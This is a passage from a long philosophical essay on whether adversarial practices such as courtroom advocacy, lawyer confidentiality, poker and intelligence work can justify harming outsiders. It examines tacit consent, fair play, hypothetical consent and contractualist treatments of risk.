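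Markovits thinks courts would do more justice if lawyers could stop pressing a case when they were about to subvert justice. This seems right about Logan. Coventry compared confidentiality with no confidentiality, but he should have compared it with confidentiality that has an exception for people serving somebody else's sentence. Markovits also finds the defence implausible where the law itself is bad or where legal help is unjustly distributed. If Ruth can't afford a lawyer and Nora can, we have no reason to expect the truth to emerge from the contest between them.

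His remaining objection is that adding up benefits across many cases can't justify violating someone's rights in one of them. If a thousand defendants get fairer trials because they can confide in their lawyers, they benefit greatly, but Logan is still in prison.

Applbaum adds that "invisible hands don't violate people". A legislature might be right to allow a tactic, perhaps because any ban would do more harm than good, but a lawyer might still be wrong to use it. Similarly, a society may have excellent reasons to protect false speech, but these are not reasons for anyone to say something they believe is false.

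### Must advocates lie?

Markovits claims that lawyers are professionally obliged to lie and cheat. He defines lying as deceiving others by asserting what one privately and correctly disbelieves, and cheating as exploiting others by promoting claims that one privately and correctly thinks undeserving.

Zipursky replies that lawyers often doubt their clients without believing that they are lying. He imagines one of O.J. Simpson's lawyers waking at three in the morning, convinced for a moment by the prosecution's case. By the time he gets to court, he is back on his client's side, and he cross-examines a witness as hard as he can. Zipursky says that this lawyer hasn't lied, because a moment of doubt in the night isn't a settled belief and asking questions isn't necessarily asserting anything.

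The ABA's rules also forbid lawyers to make statements or offer evidence to a court that they *know* to be false. Markovits points out that lawyers may still offer evidence they merely believe is false, and he thinks their duty to fight hard for a client then obliges them to do so. But as Zipursky notes, the same rule lets lawyers refuse to offer such evidence, except for a criminal defendant's own testimony. So they generally have no duty to offer it.

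The charge of cheating is weaker still. To cheat is to break the rules for an advantage, even if one deserves that advantage. A baseball team denied a game-winning play by an umpire's mistake still cheats if it tampers with the next batter's bat.

Zipursky accepts that advocates often fall short of ordinary candour, but he thinks this differs from lying in roughly the way that letting someone die differs from killing him. He says Markovits ignores the responsibilities of other people in court. The opposing lawyer presents the other side, and the jurors weigh the evidence for themselves.

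This is a good reply to the claim that advocates *must* lie, but it helps Owen less. Nora's lawyer doesn't doubt him, because Nora has told her he is right. She hasn't asserted anything false, only asked questions in the hope that the answers would lead the court to a false conclusion. Owen may not much care whether we call that lying. Ruth's lawyer can repair some of the damage with further questions, but she works for Ruth and will stop when Ruth's case no longer needs them.

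In a footnote, Zipursky compares arguing about the law before a judge to bluffing in an expert game of poker, because judges and lawyers all know what is going on. The comparison fits them, but Owen isn't one of the players. He is there because he received a summons, as are most of the jurors if the case has a jury.

### Calling it advocacy

Nora's lawyer might say she was only engaged in zealous advocacy, a kind of action that the practice of law creates and that can be judged only by its rules. If this is correct, we can't ask why lawyers may do what would *otherwise* be wrong, because the act doesn't exist outside the practice.

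But the ordinary description still applies, as Applbaum says of adversarial practices in general. When Nora's lawyer tested the witness's credibility, she also tried to make people think that an honest man was lying. Owen is complaining about that attempt, and a profession he doesn't belong to can't make this description of it false by calling it a test of credibility.

Professionals sometimes say instead that the role performed the act and the person didn't. Applbaum's main example is Charles-Henri Sanson, the executioner of Paris, who served Louis XVI for years and then, after the Revolution, served the people who beheaded the king. Sanson did his job well under both governments, but we can't infer from that whether he should have beheaded anyone.

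None of this proves that Nora's lawyer wronged Owen. A surgeon cuts a patient open, but is allowed to because the patient agreed. Owen hasn't agreed to anything, so Nora's lawyer needs a justification other than consent.

### Speaking for the client

Markovits thinks lawyers can see themselves as loyal to clients who could not otherwise make themselves heard, and he doesn't conclude that they should give up their profession. He borrows John Keats's phrase "negative capability" for a poet's ability to set himself aside and speak for his subject. He argues that lawyers who do this for clients help the losing side accept the court's decision as legitimate.

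Zipursky objects that people may regard a decision as legitimate when it isn't. He also doubts that a client needs a lawyer quite that aggressive to be heard. Markovits fears that lawyers will lose this view of themselves as the profession becomes less separate from the rest of society. Zipursky thinks that worry comes close to making self-deception the key to integrity.

Zipursky prefers a plainer version, close to the legal scholar Stephen Pepper's. The law is so complicated that people can hardly use their rights without a lawyer, and a lawyer who judged clients before helping them would leave some with no usable rights. On this view, hostility between lawyers is a side effect of taking clients seriously.

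This gives Nora's lawyer an answer to Ruth. Ruth may dislike the questions about her accounts, but her own lawyer can ask Nora equally unpleasant ones. Even a defendant who is in court against her will gets this in return, if she can pay for a lawyer or someone provides one. Owen gets very little, because he has no lawyer to speak for him and can answer only the questions other people choose to ask. Representing Wilson also required his lawyers to keep quiet about Logan.

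### The authority of law

Bradley Wendel, whose *Lawyers and Fidelity to Law* (2010) Simon was reviewing, starts from the fact that people disagree about justice and will continue to. He argues that we therefore need institutions to settle disputes, and that we should respect their decisions, even when we think they are mistaken, if they follow proper procedures such as democratic lawmaking and due process. A lawyer who acted on her own idea of justice would put her opinion above everyone else's.

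Unlike the previous two defences, this one lets Wendel explain why Owen must turn up and answer questions, because if a court has authority over Owen, it doesn't need his agreement. But the law only allowed Nora's lawyer to make Owen look spiteful, and respect for the law doesn't require anyone to do everything it allows. Wendel rejects some deceptive tactics that no rule explicitly prohibits, and Simon takes him to agree that lawyers should consider principles in cases like that of the robbery witness.

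Wendel's argument is stronger in Logan's case, because confidentiality is a duty rather than a tactic. Coventry and Kunz were obeying a rule that, as they understood it, left them no choice.

Simon and Wendel mainly disagree about how much respect such a rule deserves. Simon imagines an American county in the 1970s where a prosecutor uses an old law against sex outside marriage to charge only poor, pregnant women of colour. One of them could escape conviction if she and the child's father lied about which state they were in at the time. Simon thinks that presenting this perjury might be her lawyer's *most* faithful course under the law, given how unfairly the prosecutor is applying it. Few lawyers would go that far, but it seems right that a rule's authority depends partly on what it does to people, and not only on how it came to be a rule.

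Their other dispute concerns a real prosecutor, Daniel Bibb of Manhattan, who investigated a case for two years and came to believe that the defendants were innocent, but had to present it in court anyway. He shared strategic information with the defence and didn't try to discredit witnesses he thought were telling the truth. Luban praised him. Wendel thought he had shown disrespect for the legal system, because the decision belonged to his superiors. Simon answers that Bibb's duty to defer depended on whether his superiors had decided in good faith, which Bibb denied. Whoever was right about that, Bibb behaved well from the witnesses' point of view, because he didn't try to make those he believed look like liars.

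### What an institution would have to show Owen and Logan

An institutional justification can't give Nora's lawyer permission from Owen. It might still show that Owen has no claim against some of what happens to him, just as Miss Stone had no claim against every remote risk from the cricket ground. But Applbaum's test requires reasons that Owen could reasonably accept, and the fact that courts do more good than harm isn't enough.

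Such reasons exist for much of what happens to Owen. He relies on the courts too, and if someone smashed his machines, he would want witnesses to be required to appear. He can also accept that a lawyer will question him sharply, because the court needs some way to find out whether he is honest.

Nora's lawyer already knows that Owen is telling the truth. She could say that if lawyers went easy on truthful witnesses, clients would stop confiding in them and juries would learn to treat gentle questioning as a confession. These are real reasons, and they may be enough when a defendant faces prison, but they seem to justify less in a dispute over £10,000 worth of trout. She can make Ruth prove her case by pointing out that one man's glimpse of a pipe doesn't establish what killed the fish, and she doesn't need to suggest that Owen made it up to do that.

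Logan's objection is much harder to answer. Applbaum allows that people might reasonably accept being violated in some circumstances, such as when a strict ban on such violations would defeat its own purpose, but he thinks adversarial professions seldom meet that condition. To meet it here, someone would have to show Logan that any exception for wrongly convicted prisoners would leave people in his position worse off, perhaps because the guilty would stop talking to their lawyers. Nobody seems to have shown this. The rarity of such cases doesn't justify refusing an exception, since the rarer they are, the less an exception would disturb everyone else. Kunz also suspected there were more of them, saying in the Innocence Project's *Illinois man released after attorneys reveal another man’s confession* that other lawyers might be keeping similar secrets.

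Even if a rule passed this test, the person it harms could still be owed something. Logan sued the city of Chicago and several detectives over the police's part in his conviction, and the city settled for $10.25 million. About half was left after legal fees, loans and family obligations. Logan and Falbaum record that no one in power apologised. They also record that some people thought he shouldn't complain after such a good settlement, but he had never agreed to give up 26 years of his life in exchange for money.

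## Whether staying or benefiting counts as joining

People can agree to things without saying so. In Strudler's example, a diner who orders from a menu tacitly agrees to pay for the food. Someone who waves you into her office also gives you permission to enter. Neither Owen nor Alton Logan ever said that lawyers could treat them as they did. But Owen has lived under the same courts all his life without objecting to them, and he would certainly use them if someone smashed his machines, so perhaps he joined without noticing.

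The claim that staying or benefiting counts as joining could mean that people who stay, or keep quiet, have tacitly consented. It could also mean that people who take the benefits of a practice must bear their share of its burdens, even if they never consented. The two arguments apply to different people.

### Locke's traveller and Hume's sleeping passenger

John Locke held in his *Second Treatise of Government* (1689) that people are naturally free, so only their own consent can place them under anybody's rule. Few people expressly consent to their government, but Locke argued that anyone who owns land in a country, lodges there for a week, or just travels freely on its roads tacitly agrees to obey its laws.

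Locke thought this consent bound people only while they stayed in the country or owned property there. He denied that living quietly under a country's laws makes anyone a member of its society, because membership requires an express promise. So even on Locke's view, a traveller has to obey the law until he leaves but hasn't joined the society.

David Hume thought Locke was still claiming too much. In "Of the Original Contract" (1748), he asked whether a poor peasant is free to leave his country when he knows no foreign language and lives from day to day on small wages. Hume wrote that we might as well say a man on a ship freely accepts the captain's rule by staying aboard, although he was carried aboard asleep and would drown if he left.

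Giving the passenger a safe way off the ship wouldn't be enough to make his staying count as consent. Suppose he wakes while the ship is still in harbour, sees that the gangplank is down, and stays aboard. He hasn't agreed to sail unless he knows that the ship is about to leave and that the captain will take his staying as agreement. Hume similarly said that people can give implied consent only if they think the matter depends on their choice. His best example was a foreigner who settles in a country already knowing its ruler and its laws.

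### When silence counts as a yes

In the 1970s the philosopher A. John Simmons set out when silence counts as consent. In his example, a company chairman tells his board that the next meeting will be on Tuesday instead of Thursday, and asks whether anyone objects. Nobody does. Simmons thinks the silent members have consented, provided they were awake and knew that the situation called for their consent. They must also have had a reasonable period in which to object, and known how to object and when the period ended. Objecting must be reasonably easy, so the chairman can't require dissenters to signal by cutting off an arm, and it must not have terrible consequences for them.

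Living in a country seldom meets these conditions. Most people have never been asked whether they accept the government, and emigrating, the usual way of saying no, is neither easy nor cheap. Simmons concluded that very few citizens have tacitly consented.

The Millers, who bought a house beside the cricket ground in Lintz, come closer to having consented. They could presumably have refused fairly easily by buying a different house. But if nobody asked them whether they would accept cricket balls in the garden, or told them that buying the house would count as a yes, their purchase met only some of Simmons's conditions for consent. After moving in, they also objected in court. The judge who held their choice of house against them had a point, but Strudler's idea of assuming a risk expresses it better than consent does. They knowingly moved next to a cricket ground, so it was arguably fair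 to leave them with some of the risk.

Whether it *was* fair depends partly on what the club could have done about the balls. Strudler discusses a factory worker, Ida, who disables a flimsy safety device and injures herself. He doesn't think she has assumed the risk if a better device was feasible, even though she knew what she was doing. Similarly, the Millers' choice of house would count for much less if a slightly higher fence would have stopped the balls. It would also count only against the Millers, and not against a friend's child playing in their garden, who didn't choose the house.

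Simmons's conditions also need someone entitled to ask the question. Suppose the league of pickpockets puts up a notice in a railway station. Anyone who objects to having their pockets picked can hand in a form by Friday, and the league will treat everyone else as having agreed. The form is short, the desk is open all week, and nothing bad happens to people who hand one in. A commuter who reads the notice and walks on has still permitted nothing, because the league had no business demanding an answer. The chairman can demand one because arranging meetings is part of his job. (One could read this into Simmons's first condition, since it isn't *appropriate* for the commuters' consent to be up for discussion in this way.)

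Anyone who tells people to accept a practice or leave faces the same difficulty. A householder can make guests take off their shoes or go home because it is her house. A government that says "obey or emigrate" must already have some authority over the territory, so it can't get that authority from people staying.

### Expecting to be lied to

People inside a practice often defend sharp conduct by saying that everyone expects it, as a campaign strategist might after smearing an opponent to mislead voters. Applbaum thinks voters may expect such smears, but that only their consent would do much to justify them, and voters haven't given it.

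Applbaum's example of a used car, which Heath quotes, shows why. You may go to a dealer fully expecting him to deceive you about the car's defects, but that doesn't entitle him to. He adds that when the alternatives to taking part in a game are poor, expecting the game doesn't imply consent to its rules.

The buyer's alternatives matter because he agrees only to exchange money for a car, and we have to infer what else, if anything, he accepts. If he chose a lying dealer when an honest one across the road had the same car at the same price, that would be some evidence that he didn't mind the lies. If every dealer in town lies, we can infer from his choice only that he needs a car.

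Even people who have real alternatives may agree to an activity without agreeing to everything that usually comes with it. Strudler imagines that you ask Marcello for a lift, knowing that he sometimes drives drunk but hoping that he is sober today. He is drunk, and he crashes. You can still complain about his drinking even though you consented to the lift.

Strudler also takes up a harder case, Applbaum's American footballer, who joins a game wearing a sign that says he doesn't consent to being tackled. Applbaum doesn't say whether the player consents anyway. Strudler thinks the player is equivocating at best, and that equivocal consent is no consent, but that the others may tackle him because he has assumed the risk. Whichever explanation is right, it depends on his having walked on to the field, and the meaning of the sign wouldn't matter if he wore it in the street.

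### The "game" of intelligence

Pfaff was a major in the United States Army when he wrote *Bungee Jumping off the Moral Highground*, which starts from a tension in his profession. The Army teaches its officers not to lie, cheat or steal, and not to tolerate anyone who does, yet those officers tolerate the intelligence services, whose spies lie, steal secrets and blackmail people.

He and Jeffrey Tiel have argued that people in the intelligence world are all playing a game. *The Justification for Harm and Intelligence Ethics* (Randall 2020) reports that, on their view, the players include members of intelligence agencies and perhaps also soldiers and heads of state. Opponents may try to deceive, blackmail or recruit these players, who implicitly consent to this by taking part, much as American football players implicitly consent to tackles.

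This is plausible for a career intelligence officer. Her employer tells her roughly what the work involves, and she can turn the job down without suffering for it. But the people who will deceive her work for a foreign service, and she has said nothing to them. She probably hides her job even from her neighbours. If consent requires some attempt to convey it, as Strudler thinks, then it is odd to say she has consented to anything a foreign agent does. Assumption of risk fits her better, because people can assume a risk privately. In Strudler's example, a person sneaks past a sign warning of dangerous animals. He hasn't told anyone that the animals are allowed to attack him, but he can't complain much if they do.

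The further someone is from the secret work, the less either idea applies. Randall asks whether a civil servant in the mail room of a sensitive agency has *forfeited* any rights, not whether he has waived them. If the clerk took the job because it was near his flat, and nobody warned him that a foreign service might threaten to expose his debts, he is in a worse position than the buyer of the used car, who at least expected lies. An agent may also start a romance with the clerk's sister to get at him, and she doesn't know that there is a game.

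Randall objects that implied consent would justify too much. Torture was part of the game of court intrigue in sixteenth-century England, when Francis Walsingham ran Elizabeth I's spies, but it is hard to believe that anyone who took part had consented to the rack. Even if torture is special because people can't waive their claims against it, many courtiers might never have agreed to it if they could have. The game argument can't account for this because it relies on inferring what players accept from what usually happens to them, which again mistakes expectation for consent.

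Randall also complains that the game treats all its players as moral equals. North Korean officers spy on their own people and root out dissidents, and it seems to matter who is deceiving whom, and why. It does, but the game argument can allow for this because consent settles only what one player owes another. A North Korean officer who tricks a British one into revealing an informant's name may not wrong the British officer, who was trying to do the same to him. He still wrongs the informant's family if he has them arrested. Dissidents in North Korea, like the man on Hume's ship, haven't accepted the game by staying, since leaving without permission is a crime.

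So people can tacitly consent without signing anything, but only if they knew that their conduct would count as agreement and could reasonably have done something else. Hume's foreigner and the board members meet these conditions. Ben's wife, Lee's daughter and the man whom an advocate accuses of falsifying records do not, and the accused man may not even know that there was a trial.

In *War by Agreement*, Benbaji and Statman require less of each person's conduct but more of the rules. They argue that people who accept a state's political system implicitly consent to be governed by it, and so waive some of the rights they would otherwise have. But the rules must leave some people better off, and nobody worse off, than if everyone had to protect their own rights, and they must not create unfair or disrespectful relationships. These conditions would probably rule out the rack. Rules that meet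 them give people an excellent reason to accept the rules, but someone who has never accepted them isn't bound just because he had a reason to. If the benefits of good rules bind people who haven't accepted those rules, the reason must be something other than consent.

### Fair play

Suppose the households in a village stop watering their gardens during a drought so that the taps will keep running. One man waters his roses at night. He never promised not to, but he has running water only because his neighbours put up with brown lawns. Most people would say he is treating them unfairly.

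H. L. A. Hart stated the principle behind this in "Are There Any Natural Rights?" (1955). When people run a joint enterprise by rules that restrict their freedom, those who have obeyed the rules have a right to similar obedience from those who have benefited. The man with the roses owes his restraint to his neighbours in particular, so in this report's terms they have a claim against him, even though he never agreed to anything.

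John Rawls, who called this the duty of fair play, set out the conditions more fully in 1964. The scheme must be just, benefit everyone in it, and depend on nearly everyone cooperating. Cooperation must require some sacrifice from each person, and a person must be able to enjoy the results without doing his part. Anyone who has *accepted* the benefits then has a duty to do his share. Rawls later doubted that citizens in general have accepted the benefits of their state in the required way, and by *A Theory of Justice* (1971) he no longer relied on the principle to explain why they should obey the law.

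Tosi, in *Rethinking the Principle of Fair Play*, compares fair play with consent. Both give particular people duties and rights because of how they have dealt with one another. He also stresses that fair play requires people to repay the others by following the rules of the scheme. So the man with the roses can't keep watering them and send each neighbour £5 instead.

### From an obligation to a permission

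Although fair play usually explains why someone must do something that would otherwise be optional, Applbaum uses it to explain why someone may do something that would otherwise be wrong. He is surprised that this is the most promising defence of adversaries, but he thinks it can support at least some deception, coercion and violence under the right conditions. As he states the principle, we must do our fair share in cooperative schemes from which we *willingly* benefit, and not free-ride on burdens that others carry.

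The steel merchant who haggles every spring illustrates how such a permission might arise. Suppose she says each year that she doesn't consent to anyone bluffing her, but she bluffs the car manufacturer's buyer anyway, and he puts up with it. Then one spring he bluffs her, and it costs her £20,000. For years she has made money because he didn't hold her to the truth, so it would be unfair for her to hold him to it now. He may therefore bluff her, even though she hasn't consented.

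Strudler's defence of lies about reservation prices comes close to this, since he thinks people gain permission to lie by taking part in a practice that allows both sides to lie. Puritanical Paolo, the poker player who objects to bluffing, is a harder case for fair play than the merchant. If he never bluffs, it isn't clear what he has gained from the other players' willingness to be misled.

However, this argument shows at most that the merchant *ought* to put up with the bluff, and the fact that someone ought to let you do something doesn't always mean you may do it without their permission. If your neighbour has borrowed your ladder every summer for ten years, he ought to lend you his drill. If he refuses, he is being mean, but you still can't take it from his shed.

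Political philosophers have argued about a similar gap. Some think that a state's right to rule is a power to change people's duties, not simply a claim to their obedience. William Edmundson has argued that fair play can't create such a power. Tosi replies in *A Fair Play Account of Legitimate Political Authority* that it can, because members of a scheme have to repay one another specifically by submitting to its rules, which settle what form the repayment takes.

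The same answer would help Applbaum. The ladder-lender and his neighbour have no understanding that he may take things from the shed in return. In the merchant's case, the burden the buyer carried for her was being open to bluffs, so she owes him the same openness. She can't hand this over as she could a drill, so he can collect it only by bluffing.

If this is right, the permission covers only returning a similar burden to the person who imposed it. The buyer may bluff the merchant about his highest price, because she has done the same to him, but fairness doesn't permit him to pay her with a forged cheque or lie to her customers. In an election, a candidate who has smeared his opponent can hardly complain of unfairness if she smears him back, but Applbaum's campaign strategist also wanted permission to deceive the voters. They haven't lied to the candidates, and it is hard to see what they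 gain from having two candidates mislead them instead of one.

### Loudspeakers and wells

The principle of fair play seems to bind outsiders whenever a practice benefits them, which Robert Nozick thought was absurd. In *Anarchy, State, and Utopia* (1974), he imagines that the 364 other adults in your neighbourhood set up a public address system and take turns running it for a day, playing records or telling funny stories. You have sometimes opened your window to listen, and enjoyed it. After 138 days it is your turn. Nozick thinks you don't have to give up your day, and that people can't create a debt by giving you something and then asking for payment.

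The example is even more convincing if we ask about a permission. Suppose the neighbours have a water fight in the street every Sunday, and you enjoy watching from an upstairs window. They aren't allowed to soak you on your way to the shops just because you enjoyed watching.

Simmons answers Nozick partly by distinguishing accepting a benefit from merely receiving it. Some benefits come only to people who go and get them, while others, like the music, reach you unless you take trouble to avoid them. Simmons thinks you accept a benefit of the second sort only if you take it willingly and knowingly. You have to realise that it comes from other people's cooperation, and you can't regard it as something they are forcing on you in return for more than you would willingly give.

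In one of his examples, a neighbourhood decides to dig a well. A man called Jones announces that he wants nothing to do with it. The others dig the well and pay for it, and Jones then creeps out at night and fills a jug. He hasn't consented to the scheme, tacitly or otherwise, because he publicly refused. But he has accepted its benefits, and he owes the others a share of the cost. So fair play can obligate someone who hasn't tacitly consented.

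Few of the outsiders affected by adversarial practices are like Jones. A boxing fan willingly benefits from the risks that Marcus and Lee take, but he pays for his ticket, and nobody suggests that he also owes it to the fighters to let himself be punched. Lee's prize money may have paid for his eight-year-old daughter's piano lessons, but she doesn't accept the benefits of boxing by learning the piano.

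Ben's wife is perhaps more like Jones. If she knew where the money came from and happily spent Ben's winnings in March, she may have less to complain about when he loses the rent in April. But that would weaken her complaint only against Ben. Spending the winnings wouldn't give Anna or anyone else at the table permission to mislead *her*, because she has gained nothing from lying to them.

### Goods that nobody can do without

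George Klosko, who has defended the fair-play principle since the 1980s, thinks Nozick's example works because the music is trivial. We can easily imagine someone who would rather have her day free. But nearly everyone needs certain goods, such as defence against attack and basic law and order, whatever else they want. Klosko argues that people can owe a share of the burden of providing these goods even if they had no chance to accept or refuse them, provided that the benefits are worth the burden to each person and the scheme shares the burdens fairly.

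In a hypothetical town below sea level, residents take turns repairing the sea wall. Ingrid's excuse for not helping is that she never asked for a wall. It protects her house whether she likes it or not, so she has only received the benefit and hasn't accepted it in Simmons's sense. Still, her excuse sounds much worse than it would if her neighbours had been playing records, because she knows she would drown without the wall.

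This reply to Nozick is attractive, but it changes the principle. The man with the roses was at fault because he helped himself to the results of other people's restraint, whereas Ingrid hasn't helped herself to anything. Her obligation seems to come mostly from how badly everyone needs the wall, or from the presumption that she would have agreed to it if given the choice, and neither of those is an argument from fair play.

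Whatever its basis, Klosko's argument reaches far more people than tacit consent does, because it applies to anyone who lives under a scheme that provides such goods. But it covers few adversarial practices, because people can live without most of them, such as cricket and poker. Markets and courts are much better candidates, but even there Klosko argues only that people have to contribute. Showing that others may harm them requires something like Applbaum's further step.

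Owen already had reason to accept a summons and some sharp questions, because he relies on the courts himself. Under the principle of fair play, he also owes this to the people who have testified before him, since their testimony helps the courts protect his laundry.

It is less clear that Owen also has to put up with Nora's lawyer making him look like a liar when she knows that he isn't. The rules allow it, but Applbaum warns against moving from what the rules of a game permit to what fairness to its players permits. To defend the tactic as fair, the lawyer would have to show that exposing truthful witnesses to it helps produce the protection Owen enjoys. If the courts would protect his laundry just as well without the tactic, he gains nothing from it and has no duty to put up with it in return for their protection.

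Logan benefited from confidentiality too, since he could speak freely to his own lawyers at his trial. A defender of the rule could fairly argue that, up to a point, he therefore has to accept the same protection for Andrew Wilson. It would be hypocritical of Logan to demand that Wilson's lawyers reveal some embarrassing but harmless secret. But most people who talk to lawyers in confidence give up little or nothing for the protection, while Logan spent 26 years in prison, which can't be anyone's fair share of the burden.

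## Whether it matters that outsiders would have agreed

A woman arrives at a hospital unconscious and will die without a blood transfusion. Doctors normally need a patient's consent to give one, and she hasn't consented, even tacitly. She also hasn't accepted any benefits that oblige her to give something in return. Yet nearly everyone thinks the doctors may go ahead, and the natural explanation is that she would have agreed if asked. Perhaps an adversarial practice may likewise affect people who never joined it, as long as they would have agreed.

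In 1973 Ronald Dworkin objected to arguments of this kind. John Rawls had defended principles of justice by arguing that people would choose them if they didn't know their own place in society. Dworkin replied that a hypothetical contract is no contract at all, not even a weaker sort. Enoch (2017), in *Hypothetical Consent and the Value(s) of Autonomy*, explains why the same seems true of consent. People waive their claims by using a power to do so, and someone who *would* have used that power hasn't used it, so their claims still stand.

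The objection is right about boxing. The boxing fan whom Marcus attacks in a car park might have agreed to a fight if asked, but that doesn't give Marcus permission to start one.

Enoch considers another worry, that hypothetical consent is unnecessary to the justification. The woman would have agreed to the transfusion for some reason, perhaps because she wants to go on living, and the doctors could act on that reason directly. Enoch answers that they don't need to know what the reason is. She might have agreed because she feared death, trusted doctors blindly or wanted to finish a philosophy paper, and the transfusion would be equally permissible in each case. But if she were a Christian Scientist who would have refused on religious grounds, giving her the blood would be more troubling, even if survival would be just as good for her. So what a patient would have said does seem to matter.

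Enoch admits that this answer works less well for what people would have agreed to *if they had been rational*. Someone who says that any rational neighbour would accept a factory is really offering reasons to accept it. Those reasons may be good, but then they have to justify the factory by themselves.

### The dentist who would have said yes

Enoch thinks hypothetical consent can serve some of the purposes of real consent but not all of them, because there is more than one reason to ask people before doing things to them.

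One reason to consider what people would have agreed to is to avoid treating them in ways that are foreign to their deepest commitments, a concern Enoch calls nonalienation. He compares two unconscious patients who would have refused a transfusion, a Christian Scientist because of her faith and a man because needles terrify him. The man may see his fear as something to get over, whereas her faith is part of who she is. Enoch is confident that doctors may treat the man but isn't sure that they may treat her. What people would have agreed to is therefore relevant to nonalienation, at least if it reflects what they really care about.

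The other reason is that some decisions belong to a particular person. Enoch calls this sovereignty, and imagines asking his daughter for the salt at dinner. She refuses to pass it because she is worried about his health. The decision doesn't involve any of his deepest commitments, but it is his dinner and he should have the final say. Saying that he would have decided differently under other conditions would not justify her refusal.

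Dana, the security tester, attacked a dentist's server because she thought it belonged to her client. Suppose instead that she knows the server is his and attacks it for practice without asking him. He enjoys hacking contests and would happily have agreed. Her attack doesn't go against his commitments, but she still wrongs him because the decision was his to make. She wrongs him more seriously if he would have refused because he thinks guarding his patients' secrets is the most important part of his job.

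But suppose a criminal is deleting the dentist's files while the dentist is on a plane, and Dana breaks in to stop the criminal. She is now much more like the doctors, because she can't ask the dentist in time and is acting for his sake.

Outsiders to adversarial practices are rarely in the position of a patient who can't be asked for consent and is treated for their own benefit. Somebody could have asked Miss Stone whether she minded cricket balls in her road, and nobody was hitting them there for her benefit. Having too many passers-by to ask is a much weaker excuse for a club than being unable to ask a patient is for doctors, because the patient dies if the doctors do nothing, while the passers-by are safe if the club does nothing.

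Some people also care about being asked. Enoch mentions a colleague who would gladly lend you a book but would resent it if you took it without asking. Enoch thinks sovereignty is especially important in politics, where a dictatorship that governed entirely in line with its subjects' deepest commitments would still be a dictatorship.

### Principles that nobody could reasonably reject

In *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998), the philosopher T. M. Scanlon argues that an act is wrong if every principle that would permit it is one that somebody could reasonably reject. This theory, called contractualism, doesn't depend on predicting what anybody would have said.

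A person can reasonably reject a principle only if she has a strong enough objection of her own, and its strength depends partly on what the alternatives would do to other people. Rethink Priorities' *If Contractualism, Then AMF* explains this with Scanlon's best known example. Jones, a television technician, is trapped against wires that are giving him very painful electric shocks. You can free him only by interrupting the World Cup final for ten minutes. Each viewer has a small objection to missing ten minutes of football, and Jones has a large one to being left where he is. Scanlon compares Jones's objection with each viewer's separately instead of adding the viewers' objections together, so you should help Jones however many people are watching.

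Dworkin's objection doesn't defeat this test, because Scanlon can use the test to help settle which claims people have in the first place, without claiming that anyone has waived anything. Owen's customers could reasonably reject a principle that stopped them from changing laundries, which would explain why he has no claim to their business. Similarly, almost anyone could reject a principle that forbade all remote risks to strangers, since it would stop them from driving to work. The test comes close to Applbaum's demand for reasons that each burdened person could reasonably accept.

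Scanlon allows objections based on people's claims and status as well as on harm, so an outsider could perhaps object that someone else made a decision she was entitled to share in. But most of the debate about risk is about how to compare harms that may never happen.

### Before and after the outcome is known

Frick (2015), in *Contractualism and social risk*, thinks we should compare people's prospects before anyone knows the outcome (the *ex ante* approach), rather than what happens to them afterwards (the *ex post* approach). Scanlon originally took the ex post approach but has since changed his mind and credited Frick's work.

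In *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, Rüger (2018) discusses Frick's main example. A virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine would save them all but leave each child with a paralysed leg. Another would give every child a 99.9 per cent chance of surviving unharmed and a 0.1 per cent chance of dying, independently of the other children.

Frick thinks we can justify choosing the riskier vaccine to all the children, including those who die, even though the choice looks impermissible ex post. About a thousand children will die, and each has a stronger complaint than a child with a paralysed leg. But suppose Ann were the only child. If a healthy life counts as 10, life with a paralysed leg as 8 and death as 0, the safer vaccine gives her 8 and the riskier one gives her an expected 0.999 × 10 = 9.99, so anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the riskier one. The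 same calculation applies to each of the other children.

Rüger finds this argument seductive but rejects it. He imagines a villain who has put 26 hostages in separate glass boxes, 25 of them made of extra-heavy glass. You must choose whether he shoots at the ordinary box, killing the person inside, or at the 25 heavy ones, whose glass will stop the bullets but crack and permanently disfigure the people inside. If you refuse, he kills everyone. When you can see that a woman named Zeta is in the ordinary box, contractualists agree that you should save her.

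Now suppose the boxes are opaque, so that as far as anyone knows, each hostage has a 1 in 26 chance of being in the ordinary box. If life with the disfigurement counts as 9.5, each hostage has an expected value of 9.62 if the villain shoots at the ordinary box and 9.52 if he shoots at the others. On the ex ante view, you should therefore let him kill whoever is in the ordinary box. Rüger can't see why it should matter that the boxes are opaque.

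This result is uncomfortable, though perhaps less so than Rüger thinks, because each hostage would have reason to ask you to let the villain shoot at the ordinary box. If they could shout to you through the glass and all asked for this, letting him do it would be much easier to defend, but then they would actually have consented.

### Eight billion people and a one-in-a-million chance

The children and the hostages each get something in return for the risk, but outsiders often don't. Suppose a company puts an additive in its fuel to undercut its rivals. The additive spreads through the air and gives each of the world's eight billion people an independent one-in-a-million chance of a fatal reaction. A rival company plans an experiment with a new reactor. The experiment has a one-in-a-million chance of killing everybody and otherwise harms nobody.

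| | Additive | Experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of dying | 1 in 1,000,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 |
| Expected number of deaths | 8,000 | 8,000 |
| Chance that nobody dies | practically zero | 99.9999% |
| Chance that everybody dies | practically zero | 0.0001% |

Eight billion divided by a million is 8,000, so the expected number of deaths is the same. But the additive will almost certainly kill between 7,700 and 8,300 people, while the experiment will kill either nobody or eight billion.

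Before the outcome is known, each person has the same complaint about the additive as about the experiment. For someone with forty years left to live, a one-in-a-million chance of immediate death takes about 21 minutes off their life expectancy. If cheaper fuel is worth more than that to every person, both projects are in everyone's interest beforehand, and Frick's argument about Ann seems to imply that both are permissible.

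Suppose, though, that only the company's owner benefits, by £10,000. She would probably mind losing £10,000 more than anyone else would mind losing 21 minutes. Since we can't add the other people's complaints together, she would have the strongest complaint, and the additive would be permissible even though it kills 8,000 people. To resist this conclusion, outsiders would need some other objection, such as that nobody asked them.

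Frick accepts that ex ante reasoning can go too far. In a version of one of his cases, a miner called Jones will die unless his employer pays for an expensive rescue. The same money could cut the risk of a fatal accident for each of 1,000 other miners from 3 per cent to 1 per cent. None of them has as strong a complaint as Jones, so ex ante the employer should rescue him, even though about twenty more of the others will probably die. Frick thinks other moral principles must also count here, because the loss of life is so much greater. Rüger objects that a theory loses much of its value if its defenders can appeal to other principles whenever it gives the wrong answer.

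The ex post approach rules out the additive because some people will almost certainly die from it, and no one's savings on fuel compare with a death. It would rule out the additive just as firmly if only one person were going to die. By the same reasoning, it is hard to see how anyone could permissibly run a railway, since railways also cause some deaths.

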